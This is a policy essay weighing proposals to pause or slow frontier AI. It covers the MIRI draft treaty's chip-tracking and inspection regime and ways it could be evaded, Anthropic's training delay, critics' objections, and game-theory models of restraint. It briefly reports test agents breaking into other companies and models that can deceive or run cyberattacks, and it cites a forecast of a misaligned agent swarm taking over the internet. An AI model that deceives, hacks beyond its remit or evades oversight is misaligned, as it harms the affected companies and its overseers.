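Scott Alexander complains that critics rarely engage with proposals of this kind. His *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that both America and China would observe, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone. The opponent ignores the better objections the supporter offers him, which are that China might refuse to sign, that it might sign and cheat, and that the world might lose the benefits of AI. Alexander also quotes three prominent advocates. The campaign group PauseAI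 wants a treaty that China signs. Yudkowsky's book says the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

Alexander is right about these advocates, and right that an argument against a one-sided pause does not refute a mutual one. But the charge doesn't fit every critic. Belrose opposed a global pause as well as a national one, and Irving has since defended a plan in which one laboratory stops first. Critics can also reasonably ask what happens if a campaign for a mutual pause succeeds only in the country where people are free to campaign. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down, but that answers the question only if China remains interested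 once negotiations begin. A safer answer is to write the law so that American limits begin when Chinese ones do.

Scher and colleagues accept that a country gains little time by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

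### How compliance would be checked

Verification would begin in the chip factories, because few companies can make what frontier training requires. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through packaging, testing and sale to its installation in a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China has its own emerging supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

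Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Within 120 days each government would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored building or start monitoring it where it stands. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Officials would search using compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Foreign inspectors would watch the search, because a government that wanted a secret cluster could pretend not to have found it.

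Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips are doing. Training a large model with present methods requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. If a data centre has only slow cables, its owner can still serve customers with an existing model but cannot easily train a new one. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun the operator's declared jobs to check whether the results match. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

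Anyone who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would have to submit the code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. As written, these rules would require a Pentagon laboratory to get Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model, and a People's Liberation Army laboratory to get American approval. This is a very strict form of Hobbes's rule that each party should claim only the liberty it allows the others.

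Hardware limits alone are not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

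To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on the banned topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is practical because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and believe that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development.

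Governments would also keep spying on each other, and under the draft they would agree not to obstruct one another's satellites and other remote sensing. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. If there is credible evidence of a secret project, another country can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected government has 24 hours to open the site.

Under the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. The council also decides by consensus whether a party has broken the agreement, and its rules do not require a member to step aside when its own conduct is in question. The two governments could enforce the treaty against smaller countries, but neither could use the treaty's procedures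 to enforce it against the other without the other's consent.

The two governments together would thus partly resemble Hobbes's sovereign. They would still be much less free than he was, because each would have inspectors in the other's declared data centres and could respond to a blocked inspection by leaving the treaty or taking harsher action. The draft allows a country to sabotage or bomb a project aimed at superintelligence as a last resort. Between two nuclear powers, that threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be dangerous. Fear of restarting the race is a more plausible deterrent, but it works only if both sides would rather not race.

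### What could stay hidden

The drafters acknowledge that inspectors might miss smaller data centres. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. The drafters are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would take about two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴ operations. At that speed, 100 hidden chips would take about four months and 1,000 would take about twelve days, so a cheat could break the limit with a cluster that inspectors might well overlook. But the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, and a run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years. Small hidden clusters are therefore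 tolerable as long as training does not become much more efficient.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so he has reason to stress urgency, but many of the problems he lists count against his own proposal. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and at the faster rate in under fourteen months. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. Someone could then train a model that the treaty bans today in about a week on unmonitored hardware, unless the limits on research had held or the treaty's technical body had lowered the thresholds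 in time.

Hardware is also spreading. Smuggled chips leave no sales records to follow, and a government that expects a treaty may stockpile chips before it signs. Military data centres and secret state research are a problem even when they involve nothing forbidden, because other governments have to be able to confirm that. A small team working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice, although a government would find it hard to recruit many of the leading researchers quietly.

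The most serious gap is that a government could secretly keep copies of finished models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government trained a dangerous model and then agreed to delete it, it could not prove that it had kept no copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Restraint would then have to cover the use of AI as well as its training, with monitors on even small clusters. An agreement reached before anyone has such a model needs far less intrusion than one reached afterwards.

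A treaty would limit how the NSA uses Mythos or its successors only if negotiators decided that the models were dangerous. Every government that holds such a powerful model therefore has an incentive to argue that it is safe enough to keep.

Peter Barnett thinks governments can reverse some of their mistakes. A state that refuses inspectors may later accept them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But nobody can undo an algorithmic discovery or a model's release. He therefore wants governments to prepare now by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip-making equipment in few countries, and steering small buyers towards rented computing power so the hardware stays in a few large data centres.

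The order of these steps matters to critics who fear their own government. Chip tracking and better official knowledge of what companies are building would strengthen governments immediately, while limits on governments would come later or perhaps never. *Pacing the Frontier* also asks for the tools first. That makes sense technically, since no state will sign an agreement it can't check, but a government could keep the tools and never sign. One safeguard would be to develop and test the tools jointly with other countries, and to try them on state data centres as early as on private ones.

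### The enforcement that a long pause would need

Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett), a researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, argued that a lasting worldwide pause would require dangerously strong enforcement. Astral Codex Ten reported that participants in that debate could not agree on what a pause meant. Barnett was unsure about a short pause, but he opposed a ban with no fixed end that delayed advanced AI for more than ten years. He put the chance that society would impose such a ban at between 10 and 50 per cent.

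He estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI later chose the same number as its ceiling, and he thought that much computation might eventually be enough for human-level AI. Computing keeps getting cheaper and better algorithms lower the cost further, so in time many countries and private groups could afford to break the ban. A country that did so could become enormously rich. He pointed out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though the reward for being one is much smaller. He concluded that a pause of several decades would probably require something like a world government, with police powers over computers and over what researchers may publish.

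Matthew Barnett also doubted that a temporary pause would remain temporary. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that turned into a permanent phase-out. If officials demand proof that an AI system is safe before they lift a ban, they may wait for decades, since nobody knows how to supply such proof. Barnett would have preferred even a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence fell far short of showing that one was imminent.

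Scher and colleagues concede part of this. Their agreement would centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers, and they accept that a government could abuse these powers. They answer that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is many decades away, or impossible, is comparing surveillance that would begin this decade with a dictatorship that may never come, and will reasonably choose differently.

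Another reply is that governments would abandon a pause long before they built a police state to preserve it. Most states dislike both world government and foreign inspectors, so a pause that needed ever more of both would probably collapse. That makes permanent tyranny less likely, but a gradual slide is still possible if each new measure seems small and necessary. The advocates' own papers show how one could start. MIRI's draft mentions that the limit on unmonitored clusters might have to fall from 16 chips to 8. *The Closing Window* considers asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests people are training a model across many sites.

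The research ban is meant to prevent that slide. If algorithms stop improving, inspectors never need to look inside ordinary computers, a step Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it worked. This partly answers Howard's fear of surveillance in the home, but the ban shifts surveillance from machines to people. Tracking 5,000 specialists affects few people but intrudes severely on them. If the necessary knowledge spread, the list would grow. The drafters count about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences and perhaps tens of millions with basic technical knowledge of AI.

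The strength of Matthew Barnett's objection therefore depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. The MIRI team would prefer to prepare for a pause of decades, because nobody knows how long alignment research will take, but it grants that around five years might reduce the risk substantially. A five-year pause needs a much smaller apparatus, and a fixed end date would force governments to justify any extension and give them less time to turn temporary powers into permanent ones. However, alignment researchers may not have finished when the pause expires.

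### Whether a halt preserves an American lead

An objection from China concerns who would be ahead when everyone stopped. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and criticised technological monopolies and coercive restrictions on the supply chain. Although the initiative came two years before the draft treaty from MIRI, an American institute, the complaint applies readily to that treaty, under which a country with fewer advanced chips would agree to stop trying to make better ones.

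Parts of the draft do favour the United States. Most AI chips are in American data centres, and their owners could keep using them. China would have to halt the research into better chips and chip-making that it needs to catch up. Both council members would have to consent to any transfer of chip-making equipment, so Washington could keep blocking sales to Chinese factories. Peter Barnett's advice to keep that equipment in few countries would have the same effect even before a treaty. Amodei has added to the appearance of bias by arguing for a slowdown while insisting that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

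The United States, by contrast, has more to lose from the limits on training new models, because American companies would otherwise extend their lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China and the United States would have the same veto and the same right to inspect. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue adds that whoever is losing a race has more reason to stop it. Yudkowsky had already written in his Time essay that China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage.

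On balance, the charge of monopoly is fair when applied to the hardware rules but not the training limits. Negotiators could partly address it by limiting how many chips each side may use, or by letting China replace old chips on the same terms as the United States. The draft already allows the council to cap yearly production. Countries outside the council have a stronger case for the objection. Washington and Beijing could amend the treaty between themselves and bind everyone else, and a country that refused to join could not buy AI chips from the members. India or Brazil would then face a joint monopoly instead of an American one.

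The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either government may train. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that begins with similar steps, namely declarations and secure lines of communication. Joint tests of chip monitoring come two stages later, and only then would either government have to let the other check its data centres.

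## The case for holding back even when others do not

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that AI may differ from an ordinary arms race, in which a country is better off having the weapon whatever its rival does. If AI is likely to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, finishing first is no better than finishing second, and a country has no reason to hurry just because its rival does.

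Grace also considered a race in which careful work might make the technology safe. The right choice then depends on probabilities and values that people who invoke the race seldom specify. Suppose a country would be sure to win if it rushed, but with a 60 per cent risk of ruin, while a rival left to finish at a calmer pace would run a 50 per cent risk. If ruin is worth zero and the country values safe AI in its rival's hands at 80 per cent of safe AI in its own, rushing and holding back are equally good, since 0.4 × 1 equals 0.5 × 0.8. If rushing adds more than those ten percentage points of risk, the country should let its rival win. But someone who thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as ruin will choose to race at nearly any odds, so the argument is least likely to persuade the people who fear the rival most.

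People who think ruin is unlikely can have other reasons to hold back alone. A developer that stops training removes the danger from its next system, whatever others do, and the harm it avoids would often have started in its own country. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into other US companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

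Fewer developers at the frontier also means fewer chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake, provided nobody replaces the one that left. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used illustrative odds to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going right when Anthropic builds AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping makes a good outcome less likely. That follows if the only effect of stopping is that someone else builds the same thing just as fast. The argument leaves out any time gained because the leader no longer speeds up the field, and any effect on what the others decide.

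### Reassuring a rival

Restraint by one country may make its rivals less dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the fear that AI could one day let the United States overcome nuclear deterrence and get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest call this a decisive strategic advantage and think it may well be impossible. But a government that believed it was possible might attack before the United States gained it, and might even risk nuclear war if it thought its country's survival was at stake.

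This remedy is narrower than most of the restraint discussed so far. The United States could keep building AI, and could even acquire the advantage, but would try to convince other countries that it won't use AI to threaten their existence. The restraint would therefore apply to the government, which critics of restraint usually expect to be exempt.

A promise alone won't persuade anyone, since an aggressive government would make the same promise. Patell and Guest look for signals that cost something. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment, which costs little if kept but damages its reputation if broken. It can also pay a sunk cost up front, an instalment cost that continues for years, or a reducible cost, which it pays in advance but can partly recover later. A foreclosure guarantee, their term for a step that makes destroying a rival very difficult or impossible afterwards,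 would be better still.

Signals of this kind have to remain credible after circumstances change greatly. If AI makes the United States enormously richer, a sum that seems painful now may look trivial by the time the country could break its word. Reputation may also matter less, because a dominant country needs other people's trust less, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. New leaders will also take over, as Locke warned, or power will change the current ones.

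Several measures need no technical breakthrough. One is diplomacy, but diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so a worried rival will discount them. Another is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, a document like Claude's constitution. The armed forces would then have to accept a model that refuses some orders, and a rival would want proof that they had no other version. Hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities would be harder to get around, but it would presumably rule out some useful capabilities too, and foreigners would need a way to check it. Patell and Guest also consider changes to personnel, internal rules for using AI, highly secret programmes and war powers. These changes would make a president slower and less able to act in secret, which is part of why a rival might find them credible. More speculative ideas,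 such as escrow arrangements and automatic degradation, depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Patell and Guest concede that the United States would struggle to make its restraint credible if everyone knew that it alone was about to acquire such power. In practice, a rival will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the Americans are close to one, and whether they would use it that way. A modest increase in the rival's confidence in American restraint might be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, it needs reassurance only until then.

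Proponents of restraint reject the charge that it concedes too much to adversaries, arguing that the United States would be holding back for its own benefit. Even a war it was likely to win would do it severe harm, and at times during the Cold War it deliberately arranged its nuclear forces to preserve stability rather than to win. This is a good answer if a preventive attack is a real possibility. Researchers disagree widely about how likely one is, and if the risk is tiny, only measures that require little sacrifice are worth having.

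A race between American companies could undermine some of what American diplomats promise, because Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to send China a much stronger signal that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

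### Anthropic's example

One company's practices can spread to others and eventually become law. Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on this idea, which he calls the Race to the Top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is his own account, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also admits that Anthropic's example has more influence if the company is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

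In June 2026, according to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI and said a pause would last only if the leading laboratories joined and could show that they had slowed. By September, Amodei was ready to take one step alone.

Two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier company should treat as if it were its own. He still thought, as Belrose had argued at the time, that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now that models could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, he thought an extra year or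 two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

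The November essay turned to legislation and proposed five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
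4. A new model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it could help improve future models.
5. The government could block training or deployment when a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic had also acted on its own. It postponed pretraining mainly to protect the new model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety-related work and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). When a model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using it to make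 future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Better protection for a model's weights is useful even if no competitor slows down. If a rival state can steal the model, training it sooner may help that state more than waiting would.

The six-week delay probably does little to slow dangerous capabilities, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland estimates that it pushes them back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid AI improvement, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the automation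 of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's six-week delay helps rivals and improves safety much less than its length implies.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the disclosure tied Anthropic's hands a little, in Patell and Guest's terms, and gives some reason to believe that it really did postpone something.

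It isn't clear that Anthropic sacrificed much to send the signal. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the essay may not explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. Holding back Mythos was probably a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that waiting from February to June had likely lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead.

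Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He also thinks that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. In response to China, he proposes tightening export controls on chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be more careful.

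Lifland thinks this underestimates how much time safety requires. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, export controls and domestic rules can't provide enough time, and one-sided restraint is useful mainly as a way to reach an international agreement.

### What rivals copied

The commitment to embedded evaluators spread quickly. OpenAI matched it within a day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman conceded that the shift towards safety would have a downside but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, then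 recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They offered a starting point for shared safety standards and supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and argued that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. On that view, a developer that stops competing removes a check on the rest.

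No competitor appears to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had paused training earlier in the autumn because of what its own agents had done, so its pause is better evidence that accidents can slow a company down than that a good example can. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and claimed that it ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also continued to sell new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

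Rivals have copied the practice that barely slows them down, but there is no sign yet that they will copy the delay. Amodei doesn't rely on them to do so. He argues that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, and he wants Congress to bind every company by law.

### Motives and merits

David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, answered the September essay with "go ahead". In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they also had selfish reasons to do so, since they would face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers prefer reliable models. He accused them of using safety as an argument for rules that would protect them from competition.

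Sacks himself makes a case for one-sided restraint, and the delay in November partly met his challenge. But he is inconsistent in telling the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence while dismissing their request for relief from antitrust law. Agreements between dominant competitors about how fast to develop their products are the kind antitrust law exists to examine. Each company can slow down separately without that problem, but then neither knows what the other will do. His premise that only two companies matter also looks doubtful after Google's releases.

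The accusation about motives has some basis. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes how some of the company's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. However, a rule that benefits its sponsor may still be good, depending on its effects, and some of the same critics' objections concern those effects.

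One objection is that an audit costs much the same for a small company as for a large one, so it burdens start-ups more. This worry has some precedent. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. Sacks also objects to a draft bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. That threshold is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

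At Matthew Barnett's estimate of 2023 prices, a run of that size would cost about $10 million, and a company that can afford this can probably pay for an audit. But if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, the same run would cost about $2.5 million by 2028, and the rule would reach many more companies, as Sacks warns in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Congress could spare small companies by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, but better training methods may eventually let them build something as dangerous as today's best models below the new limit. Sacks's objection is sound whatever Anthropic's motives are, but it is more about where to set the threshold than whether to have one.

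Another objection no longer applies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* objected that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. In November he wrote that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules.

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that an industry can't police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy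 company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed.

This objection is strong against voluntary evaluators but weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would make evaluators compulsory. Evaluators without legal powers can still inform the public. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR could do nothing to slow Anthropic down, and Anthropic could withdraw the invitation. A law would also have to settle who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

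Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that anyone could enforce them as they stand. The major laboratories already test their models, and requiring tests achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed nothing. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. Evaluators have not received all the access they were promised, because companies also want to protect trade secrets.

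Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Authoritarian states could not then build powerful AI first, so Amodei's case against a pause would depend on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

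## When restraint does more harm than good

Amodei, his critics and the advocates of a global pause all rely on judgements about probability, but most of them never compare the probabilities directly. The critics' last premise is that restraint adds more danger than it removes. Writing out that comparison shows which disagreements are about facts and which are about values.

### The backfire condition

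Suppose that without restraint there is a chance d₀ of a disaster such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control, and a chance a₀ that the powerful actor abuses its AI. Restraint changes these chances to d₁ and a₁. Call the loss from a disaster D and the loss from abuse A. The expected harm, meaning each chance multiplied by its loss, is d₀D + a₀A without restraint and d₁D + a₁A with it. Restraint backfires if the second sum is larger, which is the same as saying:

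(a₁ − a₀) × A > (d₀ − d₁) × D

Restraint does more harm than good when the rise in the chance of abuse, multiplied by the loss abuse would cause, is greater than the fall in the chance of other disasters, multiplied by the loss they would cause.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies hold back while their government stays exempt, and that this raises the chance of government abuse from 5 to 8 per cent and lowers the chance of other disasters from 10 to 6 per cent. If each would cause 100 units of harm, restraint lowers expected harm slightly, from 15 units to 14. If abuse would be twice as harmful, restraint raises expected harm from 20 units to 22. With these figures, restraint does more harm than good if abuse would be more than 4/3 times as harmful as the other disasters, because restraint adds three percentage points to the chance of abuse but takes four off the chance of other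 disasters.

If the government is bound too, its own projects can no longer cause accidents, so the chance of other disasters falls further, from 10 to 4 per cent. The chance of abuse rises only from 5 to 5.5 per cent, because officials gain some powers of inspection but no exclusive capability. Restraint would then do more harm than good only if abuse were more than 12 times as bad as the other disasters.

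The result changes again if the government has no programme of its own and rents its AI from the companies that stop building. Its tools then stop improving too, and the chance of abuse might fall from 5 to 4 per cent. If other disasters also become less likely, the restraint isn't harmful, whichever danger one considers worse.

Small errors in these figures matter a lot. If abuse rose by one point in the first case instead of three, the break-even ratio would be 4. If it rose by five points, the ratio would be 0.8, and restraint would do more harm than good even if abuse were slightly less bad than the disasters restraint prevented. Nobody can forecast the probability of a coup or a surveillance state to within a few percentage points, so anyone who is sure about the effect of a rule that exempts the government is probably overconfident.

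The ratio of the losses also depends on which disaster the restraint prevents. Withholding a hacking model mostly prevents cyberattacks, from which a society can usually recover. A lasting tyranny could easily be more than 4/3 times as bad, but few people think tyranny is a third worse than extinction. The critics therefore have a better case against giving a spy agency exclusive access to a hacking model than against declining to build a system that might kill everyone.

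A short delay changes both chances only slightly, but whether it helps still depends on the same ratio. The condition also leaves out the benefits people forgo, such as medicines that arrive late. In the first case, where the losses were equal, restraint gained only one unit, so it would do more harm than good if the forgone benefits were worth more than that.

### Two games

So far we have taken the other party's behaviour as given. In a game, each side chooses according to what it expects the other to do. The payoffs below are also illustrative. They go to the player choosing the row, and the other player faces the same table.

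| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the other side restrains with probability p, the average payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Restraint is better if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, like the one in Hobbes's argument.

If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If p is the probability that the other side shows restraint, racing yields an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Each side therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have yielded.

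Exempting the government sets p to zero. A company that holds back while the government continues gets 0 in either game, but would have got 2 by racing. This is true even in the assurance game, where the company would gladly restrain itself under a rule that bound everyone. A company therefore need not be cynical to insist on Hobbes's condition that others be willing too.

Verification helps by raising p. Reducing the harm from trusting the wrong party also helps. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the confidence needed to justify restraint would fall from two thirds to one half. Irving's plan for one laboratory to stop first works partly this way, because a laboratory that resumes after a few months hasn't lost the whole race.

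### Which game fits AI

Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, argues that the AI race can't work like nuclear deterrence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but safety advocates believe that building a superintelligence amounts to firing it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as concluding that racing makes sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

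That essay replies with a simple model. The winner of the race gains W if its AI is aligned, and the loser loses the same amount. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. If neither builds, nothing changes. Against a rival that pauses, building has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qD and pausing has a value of zero, so pausing is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is correct only if D equals W. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1 per cent.

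*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that an agreement becomes feasible beyond the crossover. This is true, but it understates how much trust an agreement would need. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at exactly 10 per cent risk a country would have to be certain that its rival would pause before pausing was worthwhile itself. At 20 per cent, it would need to be about 44 per cent confident. So Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes, could be right that a treaty would be unstable, even where the game is a stag hunt. One commenter added that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which raises the crossover.

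Researchers who conclude that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma tend to have built that result into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This definition leaves out accidents, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models choose in strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too.

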